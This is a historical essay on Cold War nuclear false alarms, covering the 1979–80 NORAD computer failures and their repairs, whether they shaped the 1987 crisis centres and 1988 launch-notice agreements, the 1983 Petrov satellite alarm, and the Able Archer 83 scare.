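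On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed. Nothing had exploded, which might have reassured the duty officer, but the officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Senators Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that this was done to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

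The threat assessment conference was called to calm things down, but such a conference also sets other procedures in motion. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position at Andrews but did not take off. The alarm lasted about 33 minutes.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the error by running its computers in the same configuration, and on 6 June it succeeded. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and SAC's crews started their engines again. New software should have caught the fault but did not. This time the duty officers stopped short of a threat assessment conference, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note that Odom wrote that afternoon.

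The faulty chip became famous for its price, 46 cents, but the errors were never fully explained. A chip that only inserted 2s should not have produced a 9,000 or a 6. Engineers found tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. One of them, by Ford Aerospace, still identified the chip as the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

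### Brown's human safeguards

In November Brown had told Carter that the false alarm was reassuring on the whole, because duplicate sources of data had exposed the mistake and officers had used good judgement. NORAD would no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and Brown believed this meant the same thing could not happen again.

In a Defense Department memo of 7 June, he called the situation "very serious" and said the new alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He worried about the danger of reacting to a false alarm, and also that officers who saw too many might ignore a real one. He still believed there were enough safeguards to stop the United States from attacking on false information. But he wanted to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity", because the incidents could make American command and control look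 weaker to the Soviets.

Less than a week later, Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, suggested how the administration should answer press questions. He argued that missiles fly so fast that the warning system has to be partly automatic, and that automatic equipment will sometimes mislead. The Defense Department had therefore built in "human safeguards", people who he said would catch every false alert whatever its cause. SAC might start its engines as a precaution, but he saw "no chance" of anything irretrievable.

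The record supports part of this argument. In every incident, people noticed that the sensors had detected no missiles and did not believe the computers. But a handful of incidents is far too few to justify "no chance", and the safeguard works best when the sensors detect nothing. On the night of 14 March 1980, they detected real missiles. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands for training, one of which had a projected path that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. It took about five minutes to establish that they were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed during those minutes, the officers would have had a real missile track as well as the false numbers. Scott Sagan makes a similar point about Soviet test launches.

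Some White House officials saw the June alarms as a chance to get things they already wanted. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom proposed an outside commission on NORAD, perhaps under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary and likely critic whom the appointment would keep quiet over the summer. He also wanted Carter to sign two directives, one on nuclear targeting and one on keeping the government functioning through an attack. These would let a president absorb a first strike and respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This was a serious answer to the danger of false alarms, since a president who can wait doesn't have to trust a warning. None of Odom's proposals in the publicly available parts of the memo involved talking to the Soviet Union.

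Carter signed both directives that summer, on 30 June and 25 July. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its volume of these documents, the false alarms intensified existing concerns about command and communications. But Brzezinski had been pressing for improvements since he visited NORAD in August 1978, and an exercise that October had added to his worries. The alarms may have led Carter to sign sooner, but they did not create the policy.

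Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, suggested a wider study of accidental nuclear war to show that the president was in charge of the problem. Odom (1980) argued against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*. He wrote that the matter was in the Pentagon, "where it belongs", and that a study would attract "mathematicians, scientists, and quacks". It could also start debates he thought the administration could not win, about weaknesses in command and communications. The public learned little of this argument at the time, and the State Department (2024) released the volume containing Odom's memo more than four decades later.

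### What the investigators found

On 20 June, John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate the alarms. They reported on 9 October, and their figures show that duty officers were holding many more conference calls than before. In the first half of 1980, the officers held 2,159 routine missile display conferences and another 69 to evaluate possible threats. They had held 1,544 routine conferences in the whole of 1979.

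Only two of the four threat assessment conferences in the report, those of 9 November and 3 June, began with false data from NORAD's own equipment.

In March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD had placed no confidence in any of them. NORAD later gave the senators an estimate of two or three equipment failures a year, which suggests a much higher total, though the two figures may count different things. Without records of the smaller failures, nobody could tell whether the system was getting worse.

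Hart and Goldwater were more disturbed by how the Air Force managed the warning system than by the alarms themselves. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the equipment. NORAD also had to buy its computers under the same rules as an office buying payroll machines, so an upgrade typically took five to seven years. The system that failed in 1979 and 1980 dated from a 1968 plan. The senators made only domestic recommendations, including a single manager for the equipment and an exemption from the purchasing rules.

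The repairs covered the November and June faults and some old equipment that had caused neither alarm. The main repairs had the following status when the senators reported.

| Weakness | Repair | Status in October 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on computers linked to the live display | A separate test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain | Partly working since 29 September, full operation due in March 1981 |
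| Line-check messages looked like attack warnings | A new format with no missile counts | In use |
| Weak checks for corrupted messages | Automatic error checks | Complete |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm if one reports missiles | In use |
| SAC alerted its crews at any sign of attack | The duty officer first compares NORAD's data with the sensors' data, under most conditions | In force as an interim rule |
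| No automatic switch to a second computer | New software to make the switch | Due in June 1981 |
| Twenty-year-old routing equipment | A temporary bypass, then a permanent replacement | Funded, due in April 1981 and March 1983 |

One of the new error checks, the cyclic redundancy check, is a simple protection. The sending computer treats the message as a long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division and compares the remainders. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic, but ordinary division by 7 shows the idea. The message 000 leaves a remainder of 0. If a faulty circuit then turns it into 200, the receiver gets a remainder of 4, which does not match the attached 0, and rejects the message. The check misses errors that occur before the sender calculates the remainder, so NORAD also added software that traced each message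 through its preparation.

Hart and Goldwater noted which repairs had funding but gave no dollar figures. Their report shows that the Pentagon approved the test centre in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. NORAD had earlier failed to get the centre approved for lack of money.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the repairs in May 1981. It reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that the test centre and the new message checks should prevent both kinds of false alarm. It also wanted the Pentagon to stop requiring NORAD to use the military's standard computers, which were inadequate. Although the Pentagon had quickly fixed the faults that caused the alarms, the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post was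 still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

### Why the complaint led nowhere

The usual explanation for the diplomatic failure is that relations between the two countries collapsed. Carter and Brezhnev had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in Vienna in June 1979, but the Senate had not approved it. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

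The invasion cannot explain what happened after the November alarm, though, because the Americans delivered their dismissive reply on 4 December and the Soviets responded on 19 December, both before the invasion. Relations were already poor. *Memorandum From the Secretary of State's Special Adviser on Soviet Affairs* (Shulman, 1979), written for a meeting in mid-December, warned that Soviet leaders might conclude that relations would keep deteriorating. But the officials who drafted the reply to Brezhnev worried mainly about NATO's missile decision, and wanted to avoid giving Moscow an admission it could use in Western Europe.

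Afghanistan matters more for 1980. There was no NATO vote to protect that year, and the new alarms gave both governments another chance to discuss the problem. Reginald Bartholomew, a State Department official, wrote in a briefing memo of 10 June that the incidents "inevitably raise concerns about the dangers of an accidental nuclear war". He expected any Soviet complaint to be sharper this time because of Afghanistan, but the open record shows only questions. The Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, raised the alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance, about them. Muskie played the matter down, saying that a false signal could not lead to war because people had to judge it first.

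Warmer relations would probably not have produced an agreement, though they might have produced a politer reply and perhaps a discussion of the 1971 rules. Shulman, the American official most sympathetic to the Soviet complaint, drafted only a courteous explanation, and Moscow never proposed a text for an agreement. American officials regarded the alarms as an engineering problem that they could solve alone.

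Within a year of 9 November 1979, the false alarms had led to a new test centre, safer messages, a more cautious rule for SAC's duty officers and a Senate report, and had probably contributed to two presidential directives. They had not led to an international agreement or even a proposal for one. The Soviet government had complained directly to the president, but the complaint ended in an argument about tone.

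## Did those alarms lead to the crisis centres and launch notices of 1987 and 1988?

In May 1982, less than two years after a faulty chip put false missile counts on Strategic Air Command's screens, US senators asked the Pentagon to study a joint centre for nuclear crises. Their proposal led five years later to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two linked offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages about missiles and other military matters. In May 1988 the two governments agreed to notify each other of long-range missile launches through these offices. If the American false alarms led to any agreement, it was probably one of these two.

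### What Senator Nunn feared

The main sponsors were Sam Nunn and Henry Jackson, both Democrats, and John Warner, a Republican. All three sat on the Armed Services Committee, whose chairman had asked for Hart and Goldwater's investigation, so they knew about the alarms. Nunn had taken up the subject in March 1981, when he wrote to General Richard Ellis, the commander of SAC. Ellis's bomber crews had started their engines in response to false warnings nine months earlier.

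But Nunn asked Ellis about a nuclear attack on one of the superpowers by a third country or a terrorist group, not about false warnings. He wanted to know what would happen after such an attack, whether the United States and the Soviet Union could each tell where it had come from, what other dangers might arise between them in a crisis, and which arms control measures would help. Ellis set up a study group, which briefed Nunn in Omaha that July. Its findings were secret, but Nunn later told the Senate that both countries needed much better ways to identify an attacker.

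Nunn feared something almost the reverse of a false alarm. He imagined a bomb exploding, perhaps after being smuggled in by ship, when the warning system had detected nothing. The victim might then blame the other superpower and retaliate. A quick exchange between the two capitals could help after either a false alarm or an unexplained explosion, which is partly why it is hard to tell the two motives apart.

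In his speech of 13 May, printed in the Congressional Record's *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982), Nunn complained that the debate about freezing arsenals and renouncing first use ignored "a nuclear war triggered by a third country or terrorist group". He warned that by the end of the decade more than 20 countries would have the industry to build nuclear weapons. He also said that accidental nuclear war should worry both superpowers, but he did not mention NORAD, its computers or any of the alarms.

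Nunn's amendment told the Pentagon to study a multinational military centre for containing nuclear weapons used by third parties or terrorists, and a forum in which Americans and Soviets could share information about such weapons. It also listed several measures between the superpowers, including a better hotline and ways to give each country a longer warning of attack. A longer warning would help an officer check a false alarm, but it would help just as much in a real attack, and Nunn did not say which he had in mind.

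Nunn did not mention the NORAD false alarms when he argued for measures against accidental war. This is fairly strong evidence that they did not prompt his proposals, because they had been in the newspapers two years before and would have helped his case. He may have wanted to avoid embarrassing Ellis, but Hart and Goldwater had already published the details.

Soviet diplomats had raised a similar fear in the SALT talks of 1970, when they pressed for cooperation against "provocative" attacks by third countries. Nunn was now proposing a more modest form of that cooperation.

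### A fax machine instead of a crisis centre

Congress included a version of the amendment in the defence authorisation law for 1983, and Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger delivered the study on 11 April of that year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) lists his four proposals:

- a facsimile machine for the hotline
- a Joint Military Communications Link between the two countries
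- faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital
- an agreement among the world's governments to consult each other if terrorists caused a nuclear incident

President Reagan accepted all four in May. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1983), he said the military link would carry technical information quickly and so prevent misunderstandings in a crisis. It might have been the most useful of the four in a false alarm, because American officers could have asked their Soviet counterparts about a suspicious radar track without going through diplomats. But the Soviet government was unenthusiastic about both the military link and the embassy links.

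Moscow did want the fax, and in July 1984 the two governments agreed to add it to the hotline. The United States agreed to sell the Soviet Union the equipment at cost. Reagan had pointed out the previous year that a fax could send whole pages of text, maps and graphs (Reagan Library, 1983). The old teleprinter could not send a map of where a missile was likely to land. The fax was also faster, but someone still had to translate the text.

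Weinberger did not propose a crisis centre. His department thought that a multinational centre in a neutral country was infeasible and that a purely US-Soviet one was premature. It worried about Soviet spying and disinformation, and about a "cumbersome, extra layer" that would slow governments down when they needed to act fast. It also worried that a centre might give Moscow a legitimate channel for intervening in any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. Still, the department thought that experience with the military link might eventually show how to reduce these risks.

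Nearly all these objections apply to an office that manages crises, and much less to one that passes on technical notices, which is close to what the two governments eventually built.

### William Perry's false alarm

The best evidence of a link to the NORAD false alarms comes from a meeting at Stanford University in early 1983. William Perry, who had run research and engineering at the Pentagon under Carter, told colleagues there that he supported a joint centre for preventing accidental nuclear war. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a Stanford paper, singles out his experience of a false warning of a large Soviet attack, which a NORAD computer malfunction had caused. Perry described one possible design, with jointly staffed stations in Washington and Moscow that could exchange information about an accident or clear up the misunderstandings it caused.

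Perry was in a position to influence the proposal because he belonged to the Working Group on Nuclear Risk Reduction, which Nunn and Warner had set up in late 1982. The group also included General Ellis, by then retired, and James Schlesinger, whom Odom had once suggested as head of an inquiry into NORAD. At least two members therefore had first-hand knowledge of the alarms.

According to the Stanford paper, Perry also drew attention to earlier proposals by Senators Nunn, Jackson and Gary Hart. Hart's October 1980 report with Goldwater had recommended only domestic repairs, but within about two years he too was associated with the idea of a joint centre. The investigation may have persuaded him, but the paper's summary does not give his reasons.

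Perry's testimony is good evidence of why he supported a centre, but weaker evidence of why it was proposed, since he was endorsing an idea that others had already put forward. In his memoir, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, he later asked what might have happened if the computer errors "had occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis, or a Mideast war". This connects his fear with Nunn's, because a regional war could make a false alarm more believable. Someone who worried about either danger might therefore want the same telephone line.

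The working group reported on 23 November 1983. It praised Weinberger's four proposals but argued that better equipment was not enough, because controlling a crisis had "crucial political aspects". It said each government should make particular people and offices responsible for preventing crises. It also proposed directly linked centres in Washington and Moscow, open 24 hours a day. Each country would post liaison officers to the other's centre, as a first step towards joint staffing.

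In February 1984 Nunn introduced a Senate resolution to endorse the plan. The resolution suggested five functions for the centres:

1. to discuss procedures for incidents in which third parties use nuclear weapons
2. to keep in close contact during nuclear threats or incidents that third parties cause
3. to exchange information, voluntarily, about events that might let groups other than states acquire nuclear weapons or materials
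4. to exchange information about American and Soviet military activities that either side might misunderstand in a crisis
5. to start a dialogue about nuclear doctrines, forces and activities

Only the fourth has much to do with false alarms. It could be used, for example, to explain why bomber crews had just started their engines. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution in April without objection. In its report, the committee cited regional conflicts, state-sponsored terrorism and strained relations with Moscow as reasons for urgency, and did not mention NORAD. It apparently did not use Perry's experience to make its case to the Senate.

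The Reagan administration still preferred to wait. The State Department told the committee that the four measures already proposed would do much of a centre's work, and that it would rather explore those first.

### A smaller office than the sponsors wanted

In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986), two supporters of the proposal, Michael Krepon and Barry Blechman, a member of Nunn and Warner's working group, answered some of the Pentagon's objections. They advised the governments to begin with separate national offices that would act mainly as clearinghouses for information. The centres would not try to settle disputes, and leaders would continue to use the hotline and ordinary diplomacy in a crisis. Blechman and Krepon called the centres a "natural extension" of the 1971 accidents agreement. Their summary named two emergencies, nuclear terrorism and the destruction of civilian reactors.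 They also noted that Soviet commentators were unsure what the centres would do and suspicious of American motives.

These suspicions eased as relations improved under Mikhail Gorbachev. In November 1985 he and Reagan agreed to let experts explore the idea. The experts met informally in May and August 1986, and formal negotiations followed in Geneva in January and May 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September 1987. The official history, republished by FAS, traces the initiative to talks between the administration and Congress, particularly with Nunn and Warner. The political scientist Charles Hermann names the senators' 1982 proposal as the original stimulus, and he also credits Jackson, who had died in 1983.

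At the signing, Reagan thanked Nunn and Warner for their advice. He said the centres would carry notices required under existing agreements and could help verify future ones (Reagan Library, 1987). The expected messages included advance notice of missile tests and large bomber exercises, and the dates and places of inspections (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*).

Each country runs and staffs its own centre, and satellite links connect them. The centres do not have the joint staffing that Perry had described and that the working group had hoped to reach in stages. Reagan put the American centre in the State Department in March 1988, with Assistant Secretary of State H. Allen Holmes as its first director, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

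Under a protocol to the agreement, the centres initially had to send only the notices of missile launches that the two governments were already required to give each other under Article 4 of the 1971 accidents agreement and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The text republished by FAS leaves the two sides to agree on the scope and format of the information. Either side may send other messages as "a display of good will". Communications are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise.

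The protocol's list of compulsory messages does not include the duty, in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, to report unidentified objects on a warning system. This is a serious problem for the claim that the NORAD alarms produced the centres. If the negotiators had mainly been thinking about November 1979 or June 1980, one would expect them to require messages about false alarms. A government could still report a false alarm as a goodwill message, or use the hotline as the 1971 agreement provides. Because of the confidentiality rule, the public may not know whether either government has ever done so.

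The centres soon had more routine work than their sponsors had imagined. In a 1997 statement for the tenth anniversary, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the State Department recalled that the centres were originally meant to send "occasional clarifying messages" to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear conflict. By 1997, regular notices under other agreements had become a large part of the work. For example, the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each side to give the other at least 14 days' notice of one large exercise with heavy bombers each year.

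### Announcing missile launches

The 1971 rule required notice only of missile launches that would go beyond a country's own territory toward the other country, so the Soviet Union could test many missiles without telling the United States.

In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which began in 1982, both sides drafted similar rules for announcing all long-range launches and put them in the joint draft of a much larger treaty. That treaty was not ready by the spring of 1988. *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021), an official collection, records that in mid-May the two governments discussed turning the launch rules into a separate agreement. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the American negotiator handed over a draft, and on Sunday 29 May, as Reagan arrived in Moscow for a summit, the Soviets accepted the idea and produced a very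 similar draft of their own. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the text two days later.

Each country must give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including tests that stay within its own territory. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land.

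Such a notice might have prevented the American alert of March 1980, when one of several Soviet training missiles seemed at first to be heading for North America. The duty officers could have compared the launch area with the announced one and expected the missiles to land in Kamchatka. They would still have had to watch the missile whose projected path looked wrong, because a test missile can go off course. They also could not have trusted the notice completely, since an attacker could announce a test as cover, although a false notice could disguise only a few missiles, not a launch of hundreds.

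The agreement could not have prevented the other American alarms of 1979 and 1980. They came from a falling rocket body, test software and a faulty chip, so there was no missile launch for any government to announce.

Notices can still make a computer error less dangerous if it coincides with a real test, because an officer who knows of the test is less likely to take the real missile as confirmation of the false ones. Such a coincidence would be rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that the Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If each flight took half an hour, a Soviet test missile was in the air for about 28 hours a year, or 0.3 percent of the time. NORAD expected two or three equipment failures a year. If these were brief and happened at random, one would overlap with a test flight about once a century. Failures as long as the one on 3 June 1980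 would overlap more often.

### How the two agreements do on the five tests

| Test | Crisis centres, 1987 | Launch notices, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the negotiators know of the alarms? | Almost certainly, since newspapers had covered them for years | Probably, since Hart and Goldwater had listed the March 1980 alert |
| Does the timing fit? | Yes. Nunn wrote to Ellis nine months after the June 1980 alarms | Only loosely. A narrower rule had existed since 1971 |
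| Did anyone cite an alarm? | Perry did in 1983. Nunn's 1982 speech and the 1984 committee report did not | Official accounts cite START and earlier agreements |
| Does the agreement address the fault? | Partly. It speeds up explanations but does not require reports of false alarms | Yes for real test launches, no for computer errors |
| Would rival causes have sufficed? | Very likely: fear of third parties, better relations and the need to verify treaties | Very likely: the START draft and the approaching summit |

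The alarms probably helped the centres a little. They gave Perry, who sat on the group that developed the idea, a powerful reason to support it. But Nunn had started from a different fear, and the agreement seems to have been written with missile tests and treaty notices in mind. It would probably exist in much the same form even if NORAD's computers had never raised a false alarm.

The case that false alarms led to the launch agreement is weaker, even though the agreement addresses the cause of a past alarm more directly. The alert it might have prevented, in March 1980, was among the least famous, and there is no sign that the negotiators had it in mind. They already had a 1971 rule to extend and a draft to copy from, and their leaders were about to meet. If the alert mattered at all, it was probably as one of many incidents in which confusing launches made advance notice seem sensible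 to military officers.

### What still works in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The 1987 and 1988 agreements did not expire with it, because neither depends on another treaty's weapons limits. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

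That October, Gottemoeller and Zhukov reported in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the American centre was still staffed around the clock. Its staff translated incoming messages immediately and exchanged notices with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements, some of which covered chemical weapons and cyber security. New START has expired since that count, ending its exchanges of data and notices.

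Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), published three months after the expiry, calls the 1988 agreement a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension. One likely reason is that both governments benefit and give up little. A notice reveals only a date and two areas, and the country that sends it lowers the risk that the other will mistake its test for an attack.

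The rule does not bind other nuclear-armed states, and the United States has tried to spread the practice. In the *Joint statement on notifications of ballistic missile launches*, published by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, governments complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the standard practice. They asked every country to give at least 24 hours' notice of its launches, including the general class of missile and the launch window, area and planned direction. The United States and 40 other states supported the appeal, according to Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches*. The appeal has no legal force, but unlike the 1988 agreement, it also covers rockets that carry satellites.

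## Did the Soviet false alarm of 1983 influence any treaty?

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. This is probably the most famous false alarm of the nuclear age, and many accounts credit the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, with preventing a nuclear war. Four years later, the Soviet and American governments set up their crisis centres and agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. The American negotiators had almost certainly never heard of the alarm, because it remained secret until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

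### Sunlight on the clouds

Until 1983, Soviet commanders relied on radars around the edge of the country, which gave them perhaps 15 minutes of warning. That year, the Soviet Union brought the Oko satellites into its command system to extend this to about 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Nine of the satellites, in elongated orbits, took turns watching the American missile fields.

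Sunlight reflected off the earth contains infrared light, which a rocket's exhaust also emits, so the designers had the satellites view the missile fields at a very shallow angle. Light from the ground then had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed much of it.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox they could reflect it in a concentrated beam, and there was little air above these clouds to absorb it. The computer classified the light as a missile launch. As other clouds reflected the sunlight, it reported more launches,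 eventually reaching a total of five.

This reconstruction was offered as a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. The following year, it apparently began keeping an extra satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. That satellite could see the same missile fields from a different angle, so sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once.

Petrov's bunker, south of Moscow, checked the satellites' warnings, and he decided this one was false. He expected a real attack to begin with a barrage, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), and a few minutes later, when the ground radars should have been able to detect the missiles, they showed nothing unusual.

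A semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July 1983. Pavel Podvig, on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, thinks this may be an error. The cloud explanation also supports a September date because it depends on the sun's position near the equinox, although the people who developed it already had that date in mind.

### How much depended on Petrov?

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a Soviet launch by breaking the rules and not alerting his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) concludes that he "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster". However, the fact sheet misdates NATO's Able Archer exercise, which started six weeks after the alarm, not 11 days.

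Podvig doubts that Petrov could have kept the alarm to himself. The computer automatically sent such warnings up the chain of command, which included at least three command centres above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Petrov's role was to tell them that the alarm was false. Podvig is certain that someone higher up would have recognised this anyway. Even if nobody had, Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing.

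Podvig called the incident "all but disastrous" in a 2000 article with Forden and Postol. He has apparently become less alarmed since then, but he still thinks Petrov deserves the praise. The system's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, so it took courage for a duty officer to insist that the computer was wrong. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or said nothing.

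The historian Simon Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict straight away. He argues that commanders who really expected an American attack would have challenged a junior officer who dismissed the warning so quickly. That is reasonable, but they may simply have distrusted a system that was only a year old, and Miles himself notes that Soviet officials had little confidence in their own technology. Either way, the alarm does not seem to have caused much fear at the top.

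### Ten years of secrecy

Investigators questioned Petrov afterwards. He believed they were looking for a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping the logbook during the alarm. According to Aviacionline's *El hombre que salvó al mundo*, he explained that he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other.

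The semi-official history that gives the July date also mentions a "stern conversation" between the system's chief designer and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. Ustinov was one of the most powerful members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, so at least one Soviet leader knew about the alarm. The general in charge of the warning forces, Yury Votintsev, does not seem to have suffered for it. In February 1984, less than five months after the alarm, the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours.

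Votintsev made the alarm public in his memoirs, "Unknown Troops of a Vanished Superpower", which appeared in four issues of a Russian journal of military history in 1993. Petrov's wife learned what he had done only when interviewers visited him that year. *Zona otvetstvennosti* (Pozdeev, 2019), a book for the centenary of Votintsev's birth, includes a later commander's comment that secrecy had ruled out earlier accounts. David Hoffman told the story to American readers in the *Washington Post* in February 1999.

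When the memoirs appeared, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles was almost six years old, and START, the first treaty to cut long-range missiles, was two. The alarm therefore cannot have influenced the Americans who negotiated either treaty unless American intelligence had secretly detected it, and there is no sign that it had. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) includes a long summary of a secret American review of Soviet behaviour that autumn, and the Petrov alarm does not appear in the summary.

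Moscow arguably had a duty to tell Washington about the alarm under the 1971 accidents agreement. The agreement's rule on unidentified objects fits an alarm caused by sunlight on a cloud much better than one caused by a faulty chip. But the Soviet government could have argued that the danger had already passed, and admitting such an error would have been embarrassing less than four years after Brezhnev complained about American computers.

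Soviet leaders were already worried about accidental war before the alarm, although they could still have drawn a lesson from it without telling anyone. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come "through miscalculation". Two years later Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, wrote a memo that cited false alarms as a reason to distrust computers. According to Miles, Zagladin's examples were flocks of geese and forest fires that American systems had reported as attacks. Either Zagladin did not know about the Soviet alarm or he preferred not to put it in writing.

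Soviet military and intelligence archives are mostly closed, so the lack of evidence that the false alarm influenced a treaty is not conclusive. However, the texts of the agreements don't support the idea. Soviet negotiators helped to decide in 1987 which messages the crisis centres had to send, and the list did not include reports of false alarms.

### The Able Archer exercise

The other scare of that autumn is more likely to have influenced policy, because Western officials heard about it within weeks. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. It involved no troops on the ground, according to a NATO historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum. In the scenario, a Soviet invasion reached West Germany, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop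 the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack.

Some features of Able Archer were new or unusually realistic. Jones and colleagues list new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with convincing dummy warheads. The larger manoeuvres before it included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers. According to the National Security Archive, some of these features matched the signs of a coming attack that Soviet intelligence had told its officers in Britain to look for.

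No warning system failed during Able Archer. People worried afterwards that Soviet leaders might have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and struck first.

The claim that they nearly did so began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He described a Soviet intelligence programme called RYaN, a Russian acronym for nuclear missile attack. It collected possible signs that the West was preparing for war, such as full car parks at government offices and large blood drives. Its analysts were supposed to enter these reports into a computer. One Soviet model reportedly weighed 40,000 factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power.

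In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent group that advises the White House, finished a secret review of the episode. Its staff had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They found that the Soviet Union had flown more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, grounded its other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. The board concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". The National Security Archive fought for 12 years for the review's release and published it in 2015.

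The State Department published further evidence in February 2021, in an *Editorial Note* in a volume of Reagan-era documents. The note reproduces a January 1989 memo by General Leonard Perroots, who had been the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise. On 2 November 1983, Soviet commanders ordered fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany to arm one squadron in each regiment and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

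One squadron asked permission to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading weapons they had never loaded before. Perroots advised his commander not to raise the American alert level. About a month later, he received a report that Soviet air units in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

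Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reported as fact that Soviet crews had loaded real nuclear bombs. Perroots's memo is more cautious about East Germany because it relies on his analysts' interpretation of the weight problem. American warning officials who commented on the memo added that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on a similar alert.

### Was Moscow afraid?

Nate Jones, who edited much of the National Security Archive's material on the subject, believes that Soviet leaders feared a real attack and were preparing for one. The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer also concludes in *A Cold War Conundrum* that the scare was genuine. Within the KGB, the fear outlasted the exercise. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in September 1984 the KGB's chairman was still reminding his officers that their most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear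 strike".

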